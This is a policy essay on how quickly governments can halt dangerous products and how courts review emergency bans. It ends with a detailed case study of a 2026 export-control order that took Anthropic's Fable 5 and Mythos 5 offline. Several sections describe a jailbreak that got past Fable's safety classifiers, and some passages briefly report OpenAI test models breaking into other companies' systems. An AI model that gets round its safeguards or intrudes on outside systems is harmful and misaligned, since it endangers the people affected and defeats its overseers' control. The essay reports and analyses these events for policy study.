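These stops are all famous, so they are a biased sample. People remember a ban imposed days after a catastrophe but rarely notice a danger that officials discussed for ten years and then dropped. Suppose governments face 100 dangerous products and stop 10 of them within weeks. If people remember 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, then 8 of the 17 cases they remember were fast. They will conclude that governments act quickly about half the time, when the true figure is one in ten.

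The bias can also make governments look slower than they are. Asbestos and Vioxx are famous because they were scandals, while regulators pull contaminated food and faulty car seats off the market every week with little publicity. Adding more well-known examples to the table would not help, since we don't know which bias is larger.

A better method is to take every case of one kind, including the unremarkable ones. Igho Onakpoya, Carl Heneghan and Jeffrey Aronson did this in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), which covers drugs that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal was six years. It was a year or less for a quarter of the drugs and 15 years or more for another quarter. The delays did not consistently shorten over time. Vioxx took four and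 a half years, a little less than the median. The figures leave out any harmful drugs that stayed on sale.

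## What happens when a court reviews an emergency ban?

Boeing did not fight the grounding of the 737 MAX, and Merck withdrew Vioxx without an order, but a company that wants to keep selling its product can challenge a ban in court. In the United States, it can often get a first ruling within weeks. Courts rarely review a government vaccine contract that quickly, mainly because few people have the right to sue over one.

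### Who can sue?

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. In *Frothingham v. Mellon* (1923), a taxpayer objected to federal grants for the health of mothers and babies. The Supreme Court ruled that she could not sue because millions of people shared her interest in the Treasury's money and her part of it was tiny. By that reasoning, a taxpayer whose share of Operation Warp Speed's cost was $55 could not sue to stop it.

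The target of a ban has no such problem. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court explained that there is ordinarily little question about standing when the government is regulating the party that sues. In *BST Holdings, L.L.C. v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (2021), employers challenged a vaccine rule in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, and a judge called their standing "obvious".

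Government spending can also lead to lawsuits. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can protest the award, for example, though this is harder with the flexible agreements used for most of the early vaccine money. But bans are more likely to be challenged, because the people they hurt have a strong reason to sue and the people who receive government money don't.

People who want a court to force officials to issue a ban are in a much weaker position than people challenging one. In 2020 unions asked a federal court to make the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issue an emergency Covid rule, and the court refused. Judges can therefore shorten a ban's holding time but seldom do much to shorten the warning time.

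### What does the company ask for?

An injunction is a court order that requires someone to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction lasts until the court decides the case. A stay suspends a legal act, such as an agency's rule or another court's ruling. A court can therefore suspend a ban by staying it, or keep a ban in force by staying a ruling that found it unlawful.

For either, a judge considers roughly the same four questions: whether the applicant is likely to win in the end, whether it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, how much the order would hurt others, and where the public interest lies. Lost money doesn't usually count as irreparable, because damages can replace it. But the federal government is generally immune from damages for an unlawful ban, and lost business can be hard to value, so a banned company can often show irreparable harm.

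### Drilling: 25 days

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting an enormous oil spill. President Obama gave the Interior Department 30 days to review drilling safety. On May 28, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended work on new deepwater wells for six months, which affected 33 rigs. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply ships for the industry, sued on June 7, and shipyards and other suppliers joined the lawsuit. Judge Martin Feldman heard the case on June 21 and blocked the suspension the next day.

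Congress had clearly given the department the power to suspend drilling that threatened serious harm, but Feldman objected to how officials had used it. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010), he found the moratorium probably "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that an agency has not reasonably explained. The department's report discussed the risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the moratorium applied from 500 feet. Officials had not analyzed the danger from the 33 rigs or considered suspending them individually. They had also implied that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium, although eight of them publicly opposed it.

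"Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" Feldman asked. Nine years later the FAA did ground every plane of one model, but that was after two crashes and evidence that they shared a cause. The Interior Department acted after a single disaster that nobody could yet explain. Officials who act quickly will often have to decide before they know the cause, and they can't strengthen a weak justification afterwards, because courts generally judge a decision on the reasons and evidence the agency had at the time.

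The department lost again on July 8, when an appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium because officials had not shown that they would probably suffer irreparable harm without it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010). Four days later, Salazar issued a second moratorium and explained it more fully. He lifted it on October 12. Feldman held the department in contempt in February 2011 for issuing the second moratorium, but an appeals court reversed him the following year. Feldman's June 2010 injunction had covered only the May 28 suspension, so it did not forbid a new one.

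The industry gained little from winning in court. Companies were reluctant to restart wells that the government was trying to stop, and they still needed permits. The department approved no new wells of the kind it had banned until the end of February 2011. Because drilling required permission first, officials could prolong the stop by withholding permits.

### Vaccines at work: one day

On September 9, 2021, President Biden announced a vaccine rule for large employers, and OSHA issued it on November 5. Companies with at least 100 employees had to require vaccination or make unvaccinated workers test weekly and wear a mask. This was a mild ban, since every company could stay open, but it stopped employers from running their workplaces as they had before.

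Federal law lets anyone harmed by an OSHA emergency rule challenge it directly in a federal appeals court. Opponents of the rule and several unions filed petitions in all twelve regional appeals courts, as OSHA (2021) later told the judges. The Fifth Circuit in New Orleans suspended the rule nationwide on November 6, one day after its publication, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). The challengers needed only one of the twelve courts to agree with them to free every covered employer from the rule, including those that would have obeyed it.

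A week later Judge Kurt Engelhardt explained the decision. He thought the rule covered too many people, because it treated a security guard on a lonely night shift like a meatpacker in a cramped warehouse. He thought it also covered too few, because it did nothing for someone with only 98 coworkers. He doubted that there was an emergency, because OSHA had taken nearly two months to write the rule and then gave employers about two more to comply fully. He noted that OSHA had issued only ten emergency rules in fifty years, and that only one of the six challenged rules had survived.

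On December 17, another appeals court, which had taken over the combined cases, revived the rule. The Supreme Court heard arguments on January 7, 2022, and suspended the rule again six days later. OSHA's *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing; Emergency Temporary Standard* (2022) withdrew it on January 26. The rule was in force for about 28 days in all, but OSHA had promised not to penalize anyone before January 10, so employers risked penalties for at most three days.

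The Supreme Court majority thought Congress had given OSHA power over workplace dangers, not over a virus that people could catch anywhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022) notes that the majority would have accepted narrower rules, such as one for especially crowded workplaces. Three justices dissented, arguing that a virus fitted the law's wording about new hazards.

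On the same day, the justices allowed a vaccine mandate for health care workers, according to *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces but green-lights vaccine mandate* (Howe, 2022). The Maine Wire reported that the mandate applied to facilities that took money from Medicare and Medicaid, the big public health insurance programs. A hospital could in theory refuse the money and ignore the mandate, but few could afford to, so the mandate was only partly voluntary.

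### Evictions: almost a year

Congress banned many evictions for 120 days in March 2020 and let the ban lapse in July. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) then imposed its own ban from September 4, covering all rented homes in the country. Violators faced fines of up to $250,000 and up to a year in jail. Congress extended the CDC's ban once, by a month, and the CDC extended it three more times.

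Landlords sued on November 20, according to the National Association of Realtors' *CDC Eviction Moratorium Litigation*. A judge ruled the ban unlawful on May 5, 2021, but stayed her judgment while the government appealed. On June 29, the Supreme Court declined by one vote to lift the stay. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, agreed that the ban was unlawful but let it continue because it was due to end in a few weeks and officials needed time to hand out rent relief.

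The ban expired on July 31, and three days later the CDC reimposed it in places where Covid was spreading fast. The landlords returned to the Supreme Court on August 20, and the Court ended the ban on August 26. In *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021), the majority wrote that the CDC was relying on a 1944 law about measures like fumigation and pest extermination. They expected Congress to speak clearly before an agency used a power of vast economic and political significance, a principle lawyers call the major questions doctrine.

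Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, replied that the same law allowed quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than limits on evictions do. The country was recording about 150,000 new cases a day, and Congress had provided more than $46 billion to help with unpaid rent.

| Ban | Holding time | Why it fell | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | 25 days | Officials had the power but gave poor reasons | Issued a second ban 20 days later, which lasted three months |
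| Workplace vaccine-or-test rule, 2021 | 1 day, then 27 more after a court revived it | Congress had not clearly given OSHA the power | Withdrew it |
| Evictions, 2020–21 | Just under a year, with a three-day gap | Congress had not clearly given the CDC the power | Let it end |

The majority found it "difficult to imagine" the landlords losing, yet their case took nine months. The vaccine rule was suspended within a day for a similar reason. The main difference was that the stay in the vaccine case suspended the rule itself, so delay helped the employers, while the stay in the eviction case suspended the ruling against the ban, so delay helped the government. An unlawful ban can therefore last long enough to get a country through an emergency, though officials can't count on it.

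Judges are less hostile to emergency bans than these three famous cases suggest. Most of the business closures of 2020 survived in court. That May, the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 not to block California's limits on church services, though in November it blocked similar limits in New York. Governors could also rely on the states' general power to protect public health, whereas a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. California, home to several leading AI companies, would not need permission from Congress to restrict them, although Congress could override it.

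### Acting first and holding the hearing later

The Constitution forbids the government from taking someone's property without due process, which usually means a hearing beforehand. The Supreme Court has long made an exception for immediate danger. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors told a warehouse to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The company refused, and the city blocked its deliveries. The Court ruled that officials could seize and destroy bad food without a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards and the officials would then have to prove that the food had been bad.

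The justices applied the same idea to a whole business in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). A federal law required inspectors to stop a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Court upheld the law because a mine owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these precedents to a future licensing system for AI models. It concludes that a court would probably let officials withdraw a dangerous model's license before its developer had a full hearing, if there was evidence of an impending emergency. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and the paper favors restricting dangerous AI. Still, the emergency exception is old and the conclusion seems reasonable.

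The exception changes only the timing of the hearing. It does not give officials powers they lack, so it would not have saved the vaccine rule or the eviction ban. It would not have helped the drilling ban much either, because the problem there was the quality of the government's reasons.

### What would an AI company argue?

An AI company's best argument against a broad federal ban would probably be that Congress never authorized it. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has a general power to restrict frontier models and that the major questions doctrine would apply to any agency that claimed one. They also doubt that the Defense Production Act would be enough, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies rather than to set safety rules. President Biden did use the Act for AI reporting rules in 2023, and nobody had successfully challenged them before President Trump revoked them in 2025.

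Even with a new law, an agency that followed the usual procedure could need as much as eight months, plus the time it takes to write the rule. According to Mark and Scher, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90. Agencies can skip the comment period for "good cause", but a judge may disagree that they had it. A federal court struck down the CDC's mask rule for public transport partly because the agency had skipped the comment period.

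Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) uses similar reasoning to explain President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It cites no statute and says it does not create mandatory licensing. The article argues that courts would have immediately blocked a permit requirement that had no plausible legal basis. Companies that cooperate voluntarily have little reason to sue. Later that month, officials used existing export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

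The company could also argue that a ban violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Mark and Scher think the protection depends on which part of an AI system the government restricts.

| Part of the system | Does the First Amendment protect it? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Training algorithms | Probably | People write them and discuss them with each other |
| Model weights | Probably not | They instruct a machine and nobody reads them as ideas |
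| Text that people make with a model | Probably | It is the user's own speech, made with a tool |

If Mark and Scher are right, a ban on serving a model would raise harder speech questions than a ban on copying its weights, and both the company and its customers might be able to sue. The Supreme Court has never decided any of these questions.

Their paper distinguishes two ways of restraining speech in advance, outright bans and licensing. Courts almost never allow an outright ban on publication. The government has to show that publishing would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge did stop a magazine from printing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Courts are more willing to allow licensing, provided that the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, the company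 can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. An emergency ban on an AI model would probably look more like an outright ban on publication, unless officials could persuade a judge that they were restricting what the model does, such as breaking into computers, and not what it says.

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated anything like the bomb's destructive power. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems. The break-in would make it easier to convince a judge that AI can cause real harm, but the government would still need evidence about the model it wanted to stop.

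Finally, the company could demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay owners when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it goes too far, and judges consider how much the owner lost, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the measure. The wartime gold miners lost such a claim, but in 2024 a federal appeals court let landlords go ahead with one over the eviction ban, three years after the ban had ended. Courts usually award money for a taking instead of blocking it, so these claims raise the cost of a ban to the government but don't end it sooner.

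### The steel seizure

So far, the bans have had trouble in court but the contracts have not. If that is because judges object more to the government stopping business than to it building, an order forcing companies to produce should do better than a ban. President Truman's attempt to force production in 1952, during the Korean War, is a test of this explanation.

Steelworkers planned to strike on April 9 over pay and conditions. A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, while their presidents stayed on as managers for the government. A judge blocked the seizure on April 30, and an appeals court stayed that injunction the same day. The Supreme Court heard arguments on May 12 and 13 and ruled against Truman on June 2, by 6 votes to 3, according to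 Annenberg Classroom. The seizure had lasted 55 days. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the government defended its seizure of steel mills by arguing that a strike would cause a national catastrophe. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that only Congress could authorize the seizure, and that Congress had rejected such a power in 1947. The Defense Production Act did let the government take property under certain conditions, but its lawyers admitted that the government had not met them and called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The Court also refused to make the companies wait and claim compensation later, because it was doubtful that they could recover anything and their losses would be hard to measure.

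President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them producing, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. This is strong evidence that companies take the government to court because it coerces them, more than because it stops their work. The steel companies had the same standing to sue as a company under a ban, and much the same complaint. Whether the government wins seems to depend largely on what Congress has authorized.

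| | Congress had granted the power | Congress had not clearly granted it |
|---|---|---|
| Forced to keep working | Seizure of the retailer Montgomery Ward in a labor dispute, under a 1943 law: upheld on appeal | Steel mills, 1952: struck down |
| Forced to stop | Immediate closure of dangerous surface mines, under a 1977 law: upheld | Eviction ban, 2021: struck down |

The drilling moratorium does not fit this table, because Congress had granted the power and the department still lost. Four hand-picked cases can't settle the matter, but they do weaken the argument's second premise, that prohibition itself is slower, at least as far as courts are concerned. Building looks legally safer than stopping mainly because governments can usually pay for it, while most bans are coercive because few companies will volunteer to give up their main product. A company that agreed to a paid pause would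 have no more reason to sue than Moderna had.

A court can reverse a ban more fully than a forced production order, even when both are coercive. If a judge blocks a production order after two months, the government keeps the steel already made, but a company can switch a dangerous AI model back on the same afternoon a judge blocks the ban on it.

### Courts in other countries

American judges have unusual power to suspend a national measure within days, though other countries also protect businesses. In Germany, an objection normally suspends an official's order automatically, unless the official declares the order immediately enforceable and gives written reasons. English courts can cancel a minister's regulations but cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. In December 2020, the Court of Appeal rejected a businessman's challenge to England's first Covid lockdown, months after the original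 rules had ended.

A lawsuit against a European Union measure does not suspend it unless a judge separately orders a suspension. In 2013 the European Commission restricted three insecticides because of the danger to bees, and the manufacturers Bayer and Syngenta sued within months. The EU's General Court ruled against them in May 2018. By then the restrictions had been in force for more than four years, and the companies would have lost those years of sales even if they had won.

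## What did the June 2026 order against Anthropic show?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an existing power over exports to make Anthropic take Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic had refused to withdraw the models when officials asked, but it switched them off worldwide within five hours of receiving a formal letter. It got no compensation. The government withdrew the order after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on it. The case seems to be an exception to the view that governments are slow to stop rich private companies.

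### Two months of worry about Mythos

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. The company considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave 12 American technology and financial companies access so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. About 40 more software companies later received access.

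Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how this cooperation with the government deteriorated. Officials approved a further list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, and Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

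On June 2 President Trump signed his executive order on voluntary AI reviews, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to use them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a major developer might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so it did not exist when Anthropic launched its next models a week after the order.

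Those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on June 9. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government was among those who tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

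### What did the 90 minutes measure?

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) says that the White House had the NSA check the finding, and that the NSA agreed users could get around the safeguards.

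Users lost access to Anthropic's models within about five hours of the government's formal order on Friday, June 12, according to the timeline in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials say they spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source on Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, the deadline that many reports mention. The models were still running when it passed at 2:30. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

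The 90 minutes were therefore a spoken deadline, which Anthropic let pass. The shutdown was complete about four hours and 40 minutes after the letter. The two sides disagree about how much notice the company had. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), a source familiar with Anthropic said the government had not previously mentioned any threat to national security. White House officials said the controls were a last resort after hours of asking.

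### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter did not tell Anthropic to shut anything down. It had that effect in four steps.

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export civilian technology that has military uses. Officials usually do this by publishing rules that apply to everyone.
2. An "is informed" letter avoids that delay by privately telling one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.
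3. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreigners.
4. The letter treated using a model over the internet as a release of the technology. Anthropic would have needed a licence before a student in Paris or a Canadian engineer in Seattle could ask Fable a question.

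News Times (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence for "any destination worldwide" and for any foreign person, wherever located. Some employees who worked on the models counted as foreign persons under the rule. An American in Ohio could still use Fable legally, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and breaking the rule risked criminal and civil penalties, so it disabled both models for everyone.

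The letter also needed agreement from very few people, or "veto players" in George Tsebelis's terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, S&P Global reported. The departments of State, Defense and Energy help review applications for export licences, but Commerce does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter.

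However, the ban was broad only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners. If AI companies start checking passports, as banks do, they could obey the same order by cutting off only foreigners, and an official who wanted to stop everyone would need a different power.

### Did Commerce have the power?

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on two provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a copy of the letter described in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign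 military intelligence*.

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein thought the authority was at least plausible. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written three days after the order and before the letter was public, he distinguished three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

| What Commerce might control | How well export law fits | Whom it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Best, because they are the technology itself | Mainly Anthropic's foreign employees, since the weights stay on its servers |
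| Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack | Arguably, if the answers contain information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who get such answers |
| Any use of the model | Doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered online software | All foreign users |

The government chose the broadest option in its letter. Rozenshtein thought it would have to defend that choice as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to hold back the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend partly on whether the filters were reliable, which the two sides disputed.

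After Bloomberg published the letter, the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raised more specific doubts. The rule on military intelligence covers particular countries, but the letter barred users from every country. Commerce had also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release of it. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or source code.

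The essay also considers the government's likely reply that a foreign company could extract some of Fable's abilities through ordinary use, by training a new model on a huge number of Fable's answers. This is called distillation. The essay compares it to reverse engineering software. Programmers write readable source code and sell object code that machines can run, and with enough work an engineer can reconstruct the first from the second. Yet the export rules expressly say that giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The essay argues that if the chance of reverse engineering doesn't make that a release, the chance of distillation shouldn't either. This seems right as a reading of the rules, though the comparison would be weaker if distillation recovers more of a model's value than reverse engineering does of a program's.

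Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)).

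Courts ended the eviction ban over similar doubts, because Congress had not clearly granted the power. But a company fighting an export control has fewer legal arguments. Judge Feldman blocked the drilling moratorium because it was poorly reasoned, but a judge could not easily block this order on that ground, since the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies. The company would have to show that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

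On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, so there was nothing left for an injunction to block, and there seems to be no public report of a ruling. Feldman blocked the drilling moratorium 15 days after the first company sued. At the same pace, a judge would have ruled on the Anthropic order on July 8, eight days after it ended.

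### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the government's side on social media. He said that a partner both sides trusted had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but he refused. Sacks described the danger as that of a working cyber weapon. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but did not describe the evidence. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

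Kessler told Congress in July that the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." For the details, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

Anthropic considered the danger minor. On June 12 it said that the technique it had heard about amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the demonstration it had seen found a few simple, known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also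 says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after an upgrade and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but its claims, unlike the government's public statements, are specific enough for others with Amazon's report to check. Still, the two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic compared what Amazon had got out of Fable with what people could get from other models. Officials seem to have worried about what else the same method could unlock, since only the safeguards separated Fable's users from Mythos. Getting past those safeguards would reveal a weakness even if the output itself was harmless.

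Anthropic responds that it had set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a trick that gets through the margin wouldn't necessarily work on dangerous requests. It also says no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a whole class of harmful behavior. The dispute therefore depends on whether Amazon's method would have worked for more dangerous tasks, which the published evidence doesn't settle.

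The jailbreak may also not have been the real reason for the order. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, lists two other explanations that people in the industry were discussing: the South Korean company's access to Mythos, and an earlier quarrel that had led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Sacks denied any connection with that quarrel, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

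### The way back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. Government officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could get around, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. According to Fortune (2026), the talks resumed with co-founder Tom Brown meeting Lutnick, and Amodei's hands-off role reduced friction.

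On June 26 Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and he exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations at any time. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day.

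By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply computing power for official tests. Officials did not get the perfect safeguards they had reportedly demanded, but Anthropic agreed to cooperate more than the executive order required.

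Both sides had reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the threat of another shutdown could have hurt the sale. Rozenshtein thought the government feared that a long ban would shake confidence in the American AI industry. The order had also taken Mythos 5 away from the companies using it to repair their software. Foreign politicians complained too, including Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

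### The three clocks

| Clock | Counted from | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | The announcement of Mythos in April | About two months |
| | The launch of Fable on June 9 | 3 days |
| | Jassy's calls on June 11 | 1 day |
| Execution time | The letter | Under 5 hours |
| Holding time, Mythos 5 | The letter, until the first partners were cleared | 14 days |
| Holding time, Fable 5 | The letter, until the controls ended | 18 days |

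How much warning officials had depends on what they feared. If they feared this particular jailbreak, they acted in about a day, faster than the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. If they feared a public model built on Mythos, they had known about the underlying abilities since April and had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

The execution of the order is the clearest evidence against the idea that stopping is slow. Officials needed no new law, payment or court order, even though investors valued the company at $965 billion. They also didn't need a disaster, unlike the officials who closed Germany's reactors or banned New Zealand's semi-automatic guns. Nobody has shown that the jailbreak harmed anyone. Bad feeling between the administration and Anthropic may have partly taken the place of a disaster in pushing officials to act. If so, they might hesitate longer over a company they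 liked.

The government also needed coercion to get the shutdown that day. Anthropic turned down a spoken request in the afternoon and obeyed a written order that evening.

But Anthropic was close to an ideal target. It was a single company that ran the two products on machines it controlled or rented, and it chose to comply first and argue afterwards. Amodei had written that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against political favoritism, and the company repeated this point while condemning how officials had acted. Its other models stayed online, so customers lost its best product but could still use the service. A company that had only one model, or that thought the government should not interfere, would have had more reason to fight the order.

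Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued in an interview for *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that this kind of control works only if every company with a sufficiently capable model is within American jurisdiction and has a good working relationship with the government. Chinese developers are outside that jurisdiction. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) adds that once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can in practice stop them from spreading. If Anthropic's tests were right, other models could already do what worried officials about Fable, so the order, though fast, removed little of the danger.

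The order also stopped access rather than development. It did not prevent Anthropic's American staff from training a successor to Fable, although losing their foreign colleagues would have slowed them down. Export controls are a natural tool against foreigners who might misuse a model, but they are poorly suited to harm that a model causes inside a developer's own systems. In July, models that OpenAI was testing, not selling, broke into Hugging Face. This time the White House reportedly only monitored the situation, even though the incident had a real victim.

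The stop's 18-day length is harder to interpret. It would be a sign of weakness if the government gave in to commercial pressure, but officials had said from the start that Fable could return once Anthropic dealt with the problem. A pause that ends with a repair has served its purpose, as the grounding of the 737 MAX did. The two sides dispute whether there was a serious problem to repair. Either way, the government chose to end the stop, so the episode doesn't show how long one would last against a developer that refused to cooperate and went to court.

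### From one order to a system of approval

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. The company said it did this at the government's request and had shared the partners' names with officials. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news". Twelve days later, on July 8, the administration approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

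OpenAI consented to the government's request to hold back a launch, and the government paid nothing for it. OpenAI presumably had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington, but it had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. Holding back a launch is easier than withdrawing a product that people already use.

Officials have been fairly open about the pressure. One told Axios in June that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't.

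The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the order, the OpenAI request and the voluntary framework together amount to a licensing system, even though the June executive order disclaims one. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects to secret rules that a president could use to reward friends and punish enemies. For example, officials could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. McGuire also thinks the voluntary framework is mandatory in practice, but he considers the change a logical response to what the models can do and objects mainly to the chaotic way officials made it.

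Before June, a developer could release a frontier model unless the government acted. If these critics are right, the developer of a sufficiently capable model now has good reason to wait for approval, so delay helps the government. That could make the next release easier to stop, because officials would be refusing permission instead of withdrawing a product from the market. But the system depends on a threat whose legal basis no court is known to have tested, and a lawsuit by one developer could show that basis to be weak. The system also covers only release, so a developer can train whatever it likes while it waits.

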